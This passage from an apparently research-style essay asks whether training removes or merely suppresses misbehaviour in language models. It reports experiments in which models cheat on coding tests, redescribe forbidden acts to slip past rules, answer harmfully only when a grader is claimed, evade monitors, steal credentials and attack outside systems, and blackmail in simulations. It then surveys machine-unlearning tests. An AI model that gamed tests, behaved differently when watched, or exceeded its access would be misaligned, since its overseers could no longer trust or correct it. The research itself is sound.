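Khursheed and colleagues then rewarded the models for passing tests in coding environments where cheating was possible. The original model's cheating on a separate set of impossible programming tasks rose from 3% to 38%, and the character-trained models also learned to cheat. In some runs, about a quarter of the training consisted of constitution questions, including questions about not gaming a metric, and the judge rewarded good answers. The models learned to endorse the rule in conversation, but they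 cheated on the programming tasks no less than before. These conversations were single questions and answers, and Khursheed and colleagues think that rewarding the rule in longer agentic tasks might work better.

In another experiment, they rewarded the models for answering harmful requests written in one particular style, and penalised such answers when the requests were written plainly. After 60 steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of new requests in that style, and the character-trained models to 60%. By 120 steps the rates were nearly equal. A version whose constitution had no rule against harm learned about as slowly as the other character-trained models, so the rule did not cause the delay.

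The rule did affect how the models reasoned. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models argued that their rules did not cover the request, for instance because an improvised blade was just a small weapon. The original model did so before 34% of its harmful answers. Much as Turner feared, the trained models got around a prohibition, by redescribing the forbidden act. Putting the constitution back into the prompt reduced harmful answers in all twelve trained models tested, but most of the effect of the training remained.

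In one of the two sets of programming tasks, automatic monitors also caught fewer of the character-trained models' cheats than of the original model's. A related risk is that penalising the visible signs of misbehaviour removes only the signs.

### When someone is grading

Every trained model has been graded, and Khursheed and colleagues tested whether that context can act as a trigger. In a single run on the original GPT-OSS-20B, without character training, they rewarded harmful answers when the user claimed to be one of the model's graders and penalised them otherwise. Before this training, the model gave no harmful answers to the test requests, with or without the claim. Afterwards, it gave harmful answers to 96% of requests with the claim and under 1% of those without it.

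The model took time to confine its harmful answers to requests that came with the claim. Midway through training, it also answered up to a third of the harmful requests without the claim, and the penalties then reduced these answers again. So the penalties in one context did not undo what the rewards had taught in the other. In 94% of the harmful answers, the model's reasoning included the grader's preference for full answers as a reason to comply, and in 22% the model noted that the conversation might be a test. The effect also spread to a reworded version of the claim, and less strongly to versions that denied it.

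Khursheed and colleagues deliberately rewarded this difference, so their run shows that a model can learn it but not that ordinary training would produce it. Richard Qi, Benjamin Wright and colleagues (2026) came closer to ordinary training in *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*. They trained a large Anthropic model on 80 production environments that they knew to be open to cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key. Before this training, the model never made unauthorised attacks. The trained model's reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader, but it appeared aligned where there was no clear grader and no misbehaviour that would earn a high reward.

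No one had penalised this model's cheating, so its good conduct elsewhere did not come from a correction. But it would pass many tests of general conduct, and a developer who added more training on general conduct would correct the model where it already behaved well.

To measure reward-seeking, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, change what a model believes about its grader. By their definition, a model seeks reward if its behaviour depends on what it thinks the grader rewards. They illustrate the difficulty with a game-playing agent that was rewarded for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of a level. The agent learned to run to the right, and no one could tell from its score that it was not looking for the coin.

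Telling a model that it is being tested can also improve its behaviour. Golechha and colleagues told a cheating 32-billion-parameter model that it was under evaluation, and it misbehaved less than when they told it to act ethically. They tested only two models, and the differences were small. If the effect is real, a model could behave best in the tests that developers use to decide whether a correction has worked.

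### Corrections that spread

Some corrections carry over to situations that their trainers left out. After being rewarded for cheating on code, the character-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original model on the short writing tasks. Rewarding harmful answers made the original model lie more in a test of honesty but hardly changed the character-trained models. The character-trained models also mostly kept their preference for the listed cheeses, although their preference for America often faded.

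Khursheed and colleagues also cite cases in which the effects of good training survived later training. Schoen and colleagues found that the effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly when a model later learned other skills. Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded models for broadly beneficial behaviour, and these models resisted harmful fine-tuning better than models with the same amount of other training. However, Baines and colleagues found that a small share of conflicting examples could erase the effects of alignment training given early in a model's development. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that good character survives better when later training does not reward its opposite. These results fit that suggestion, as does the contrast between the mixtures and the sequence in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments.

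Explaining the reasons for a rule may also help a correction spread. Kutasov and colleagues found that it can, but Khursheed and colleagues found that models behaved much the same whether or not their constitutions gave reasons. Khursheed and colleagues trained each constitution only once, on one fairly small model, so their result is weak evidence against explanations in general.

Results for large commercial models are similarly mixed. Researchers at Anthropic found leading models resorting to blackmail and corporate espionage in simulated workplaces. The company has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but its researchers still found concerning behaviour when they tested the models in new simulated workplaces.

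## How to tell removal from suppression in a neural network

Developers can read every weight in a network, which nobody can do with a rat's brain, but they don't know which weights make up a tendency to cheat. They therefore need a criterion for telling whether a correction removed the tendency or only suppressed it.

Most work on telling removal from suppression comes from machine unlearning, a field that tries to make trained networks forget particular data or knowledge, such as a person's private records or instructions for making a weapon. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, distinguishes three levels of success. At the lowest, the model no longer produces the material in ordinary use. At the next, its internal representations of the material are weaker. At the highest, it behaves like a model trained from scratch without the material.

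A developer who claims to have removed a behaviour could mean any of five things:

- No input brings the behaviour out.
- The network relearns it no faster than a network that never had it.
- Probes of the network's internal activity find no trace of it.
- No identifiable component causes it when switched on.
- The network is indistinguishable from one trained without it.

### No input brings it out

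A tester can try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 prompts of just ten tokens. If the true rate of misbehaviour is p, the chance of seeing none in n answers is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A thousand clean answers therefore make a rate above 0.3% unlikely, but a rate of 0.3% would still produce about 3,000 bad answers in a million. This estimate also holds only if later prompts resemble the tested ones. A tester who gave the sleeper agents only prompts set in 2023 could have collected any number of clean answers.

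According to *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning, methods that change a model's weights rely on the assumption that its answers to a held-out quiz adequately measure what it still knows. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) describe a case where this kind of evidence was misleading. Models treated with RMU, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful topics, withstood many automated attacks, but people still extracted harmful information with handwritten prompts.

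The criterion can also be too strict. A model with no tendency to cheat may still cheat if a user asks for a demonstration or pastes in ten examples. We would not expect good behaviour on every possible input even from a model that had never been trained to cheat.

### Relearning no faster than a fresh network

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, measured relearning in image classifiers by counting how many passes through the forgotten images a network needed before its error score fell to a fixed threshold. After some simple forgetting methods, such as running the training backwards, networks failed on a forgotten class almost as reliably as if they had never seen it. They then relearned the class very quickly, so most of the information was still there.

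Slow relearning is weaker evidence of removal. Broomer and Bouton's punished rats relearned slowly, but renewal showed that they had not lost the habit of pressing. A network can also relearn slowly because of a treatment such as RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's representations of harmful material to make fine-tuning harder. When Deeb and Roger searched more widely over learning rates and lengths of training, they recovered as much accuracy from a model treated with RepNoise as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

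Fast relearning can also mislead, because a network with good general skills may pick up a new behaviour quickly. Deeb and Roger criticise earlier studies for counting relearning steps without a reliable baseline. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) uses a model retrained without the data to be forgotten as its baseline. Models treated with several standard methods recovered the forgotten facts rapidly. The paper's own method resisted relearning better than these, but not as well as retraining did.

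Other recent methods have similar trouble. *BLADE* (2026) reports a combined score for forgetting and retained quality of 0.97 out of 1 on one set of invented biographies, far above most rivals, but a single pass of fine-tuning on the forgotten data weakened its forgetting. In *Less is More* (2026), 30 passes over a fifth of the forgotten data partly restored what the model had lost. The paper presents this as a test of how long the suppression lasts and does not claim that the test could certify complete erasure.

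### Recovering facts without teaching them again

A tester who retrains a model on the forgotten facts can't easily tell whether it is recovering them or learning them again. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by retraining the model on some of the facts and testing it on others, much as Zheng and colleagues did with their invented people.

They first define removal precisely. Suppose that a model has unlearned whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the true answer had been 1949, and the model had been trained accordingly, its weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. In symbols, if Y is the answer, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning procedure, removal means

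I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Mutual information, I, is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Identifying the right year from two equally likely ones takes one bit. If someone with the weights could pick the right year 90% of the time, the weights would still hold about 0.53 of that bit.

Nobody can calculate how much information remains in a large network after unlearning, so Deeb and Roger estimate it. They took sets of multiple-choice questions, such as the years of historical events, in which knowing some answers doesn't help with the others, and divided each set into five parts of 157 questions. They made the model, mainly Llama 3 8B, unlearn all five parts, retrained it on four and tested it on the fifth. After each of three unlearning methods, its score was at least 88% of the original model's score after the same retraining.

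The result was different for invented birthdays that Deeb and Roger had taught the model in a short extra round of training. After two of the three methods, the retrained model scored less than 35% as well as the original. Even that may overstate how much of the information remained, because a model that had never seen the birthdays reached up to 31.2% after the same retraining, mostly by guessing. If the original model was nearly perfect, a model with the birthdays completely removed would still have scored about 31% as well.

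Model organisms that researchers train to cheat also learn their misbehaviour in a short extra round of training, so a remedy that works on them may work less well on a tendency that a model picked up over months of ordinary training.

Deeb and Roger also built a case where they knew the information had survived. They taught a model birthdays while keeping the second half of its layers fixed, then made it unlearn some of them while keeping the first half fixed. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on other unlearned birthdays soon brought it back to 83%. They accept that the test could miss surviving information if a model stored each fact in a different place. The test can therefore show that information survived, but not that it was removed.

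To test whether penalties removed a model's cheating or only suppressed it, an experimenter could penalise several kinds of cheating, reward some of them again, and check whether the others return. But kinds of cheating are related, so a model rewarded for one kind may take up another for the first time. The experimenter would therefore have to give the same rewards to a model that had never cheated, for comparison.

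### No trace for a probe to read

A probe is a small program that researchers train to read information from a network's internal activity. It can reveal information that never reaches the output, as a tiny example shows. Suppose that a network's last layer receives two numbers, x and s. The number x determines the answer, and s records a supposedly forgotten fact as +1 or −1. The scores are:

- "yes": x + 5s
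- "no": −x + 5s

The probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, 2x, so s cancels out. No one can infer the fact from the answers, but a probe can recover it perfectly.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, prove a general version. They call the final layer ε-insensitive to a change in the internal activity if the change shifts every score by the same amount, give or take ε. In the example, ε is 0 for changes in s. Under some assumptions about noise, the information that leaks into each output token is at most ε² times the variance of the hidden signal. The amount of information in the internal activity doesn't depend on ε.

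To test whether unlearning removes knowledge or only suppresses it, researchers trained a probe at each layer on some of the questions a model had been trained to forget, then tested it on others. One question was about the year a television presenter hosted a stag party. After a common unlearning method, the model answered 2004, but the probe on one of its later layers gave the correct year, 2005.

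A weak probe can miss what a stronger one finds. Simple probes that chose among fixed answers had seemed to find no forgotten material in models treated with RMU, but Reisizadeh and colleagues recovered much of it with probes that could generate free-form answers. They then trained models to resist such probes. After further training on a few of the forgotten news stories, these models recovered 19% less of the knowledge than models treated with an earlier method designed to resist relearning. This is a modest gain, and training against one kind of probe may only move the information to where that kind can't detect it.

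Finding a trace of a tendency in a network doesn't show that the tendency survived. Luo and colleagues trained models that still represented the deleted rules long after the models had stopped using them. Golatkar and colleagues point out that some information about forgotten data can be inferred without seeing the data. For example, a network that has never seen a particular set of face photographs can still predict that most of them show two eyes.

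Internal similarity can mislead in the same way when the lost behaviour is a good one. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2025) studied models whose refusals had weakened after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions. The paper compared how unlikely a set of harmful texts was under each model before and after fine-tuning. For Llama 2 7B the correlation was 0.992, against 0.056 for texts from the new task, and the paper concluded that fine-tuning had shifted the safety behaviour to less influential parts of the network without erasing it. But the correlation would be exactly 1 if fine-tuning had made every harmful text more likely by the same factor, and the model might then refuse far less.

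### No component that switches it on

Sometimes researchers can find a part of the network that drives a behaviour. In a network that Golatkar and colleagues trained to read handwritten digits, some filters (small pattern detectors) specialised in the digit 5. Those filters were different in a second network trained from the same starting point without any 5s, while other filters were the same in both. The proposed test is to strengthen such a part's activity after the correction and see whether the behaviour returns. Researchers did something close to this when they used GPT-2's surviving weights to elicit toxic text.

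If the behaviour returns, the network still contains something that can produce it. Even if it doesn't return, the network may still be able to produce it in another way, as Glass and colleagues' models did when they started refusing again. Reisizadeh and colleagues similarly object that unlearning methods that edit particular features assume the information is concentrated in a few places.

The most prominent parts of a network's activity can be the least informative about whether something was removed or only suppressed. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) divides a model's internal activity into directions, ordered by how much of the variation each explains. Unlearning mostly changed the few dominant directions and left the minor ones alone. Relearning mostly restored the dominant ones, so the large change was easy to reverse.

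A strong enough intervention can also cause misbehaviour in a network that never had a tendency towards it. Any model that can recognise cheating has some internal activity that represents it, and amplifying that activity tenfold might make the model cheat.

### Indistinguishable from a network trained without it

Golatkar and colleagues proposed the standard that machine unlearning still aims at. Training involves chance, so they compare the range of networks that each procedure could produce:

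KL( P(S(w) | D) ‖ P(S₀(w) | Dr) ) = 0

Here w stands for the trained weights, S for the forgetting procedure, D for the full data and Dr for the data without the part to be forgotten. S₀ is a procedure that doesn't depend on the forgotten part. KL measures how different two probability distributions are and is zero only if they are the same. If the equation holds, no examination of the weights can reveal whether the network saw the forgotten data. Setting every weight to zero would satisfy the equation, so the difficulty is satisfying it while keeping the network useful.

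For a network that recognises ten celebrities, they tried to erase 100 photographs of one of them:

| Treatment | Errors on the forgotten photographs | Errors on new photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10.2% |
| Retrained without the photographs | 15.3% | 10.3% |
| Removing that person as a possible answer | 100% | 18.2% |
| Training on random labels | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| Their method (adding noise to the weights) | 8.0% | 14.5% |

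The target error rate on the erased photographs is 15.3%, because a network that never saw them would still recognise most of them from other pictures of the same person. Getting them all wrong would reveal which photographs someone had tried to erase. The paper's method came about halfway to the target and made the network worse at its task.

Researchers often compare only outputs, which can mislead even when the outputs match almost perfectly. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained one model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs almost matched in both languages. When both models were later trained on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A third network, trained from random weights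 to imitate the English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as that model did.

Training a fresh network to copy a model's behaviour may remove a tendency as well as test for one. Lee and colleagues suppressed a model's Korean with ordinary unlearning methods, then trained a fresh network to imitate the result, which substantially slowed relearning. In a version that needed less computation, they partly randomised the suppressed model's weights before the imitation. At its strongest setting, this version resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on filtered data, with 60–80% of the computation that retraining took. Whether copying would remove a tendency to cheat would depend on how much the suppressed model still cheated during the copying.

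*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that a network's weights cannot show whether it has unlearned something. Each training step averages the effects of a small batch of examples, and different batches can have almost the same average. The network's owner can therefore replace every batch in the training log that contains a disputed example with another that produces nearly the same step. The weights stay the same, but the log now shows a run that never used the example.

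Thudi and colleagues argue that different training examples can produce nearly the same network, so a developer asked to remove an example could claim the network was trained without it and leave the network unchanged. They conclude that unlearning is well defined only for the procedure that produced a network, and that outsiders need to be able to audit that procedure. *zkUnlearner* (2025) describes a system that uses cryptographic proofs to verify the procedure and resist forged batches, which substitute other examples to imitate the original updates.

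Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) reply in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* that forgery is harder than this suggests. Recomputing a training step on other hardware gives slightly different weights, but the errors from existing forgeries are often several orders of magnitude larger, so an auditor could detect them. This supports auditing training logs, but it does not refute the point that different data can lead to the same weights.

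A network's training history matters less for removing unwanted behaviour than for deleting data. Someone who wants her photographs deleted cares whether the network's owner used them, but a developer who wants to stop cheating cares what the network will do. Networks with identical weights behave the same whatever their histories, so if training without cheating could have produced the same network, the cheating has left nothing in it that could affect its behaviour.

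The harder problem is choosing which model to compare against. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) points out that definitions based on retraining generally can't be audited, and proposes a statistical test that doesn't need the retrained model. With misbehaviour, it may not be clear what the retrained model should be. GPT-OSS-20B followed misleading hints 26% of the time before anyone trained it to. A treated copy that still followed 26% of hints could be indistinguishable from a model without the bad training, but it would still cheat.

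### Knowing how to cheat and tending to cheat

Unlearning research mostly concerns capabilities. Knowing how to make a weapon is dangerous in itself, so Deeb and Roger object to tests that measure only a model's propensity to use that knowledge. With cheating, the concern is the tendency, so it is acceptable for a model to still know how to cheat if it is no longer inclined to.

Asking a model to list ways of passing a test dishonestly measures its ability to cheat. To measure its tendency to cheat, researchers can give it a hard task with an editable test file and not mention cheating. Relearning speed, probes and switched-on components are all sensitive to the ability, so each can make a model that no longer tends to cheat look as if it still does.

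A treated model may relearn cheating quickly because it still knows about cheating, so testing for a surviving tendency requires a comparison model with the same knowledge. Suppose that, once cheating is rewarded, a model that has never encountered cheating takes it up in 500 steps, a model that has read about cheating but was never rewarded for it takes 200, and the treated model takes 150. Knowledge then accounts for 300 of the 350 steps the treated model saved, and a surviving tendency accounts for at most 50.

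### Removal as a matter of degree

There is arguably no sharp line between removal and suppression. Enough training can make almost any network cheat, including one that has been thoroughly corrected. The training that taught the cheating also adjusted weights throughout the network, and no practical correction restores them all. Golatkar and colleagues concede that their definition allows for an attacker who knows the whole training procedure and could, for example, simulate every possible run of it. Against such an attacker, hardly any treatment would count as complete. In the experiments, Luo and colleagues' models lost the deleted rules gradually, and Lee and colleagues could choose how much compute to spend on resistance to relearning.

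Removal comes in degrees, as sceptics argue, but those degrees can be measured. Any network can be retrained to cheat, including one that never cheated, so the test is how differently a penalised network and one that never cheated respond to retraining. Traces of cheating left in the weights matter only if they contribute to that difference. Golatkar and colleagues suggest limiting claims of removal to realistic ways of examining a network.

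One simple measure is the share of the tendency that remains:

share remaining = (treated − control) / (untreated − control)

Each term is a rate of misbehaviour in the same test. The control has the same knowledge but never acquired the tendency. With invented numbers, three tests might give:

| Test | Control | Treated | Untreated | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming tasks like those in the correction | 1% | 1% | 81% | 0% |
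| Spreadsheet tasks | 1% | 21% | 81% | 25% |
| Programming tasks after 100 steps of rewarded cheating | 10% | 50% | 90% | 50% |

The largest share across the tests counts, because a good result in one test doesn't cancel a bad one in another. Odds can give a different result from percentage points, as they did for Gupta and colleagues' models. Training runs also differ by chance, so a careful experimenter would train several controls.

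If a model acquired a behaviour late in training, a control need not be expensive. The developer can go back to a copy saved before the cheating began and repeat the later training without the opportunities to cheat. If the tendency came from the original training on text, a control may be too expensive to build, and the developer would have to admit that the claim of removal is untested. This measure would also miss a hidden trigger outside the tested situations.

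A claim that a treatment has removed a learned motivation applies only to a stated range of situations and a stated amount of retraining. The claim holds if, after that retraining, the network misbehaves no more than a matched control in any of those situations, within a stated margin. If the network behaves well where it was corrected but misbehaves more than the control, by more than that margin, anywhere else in the range, the treatment has only suppressed the motivation.
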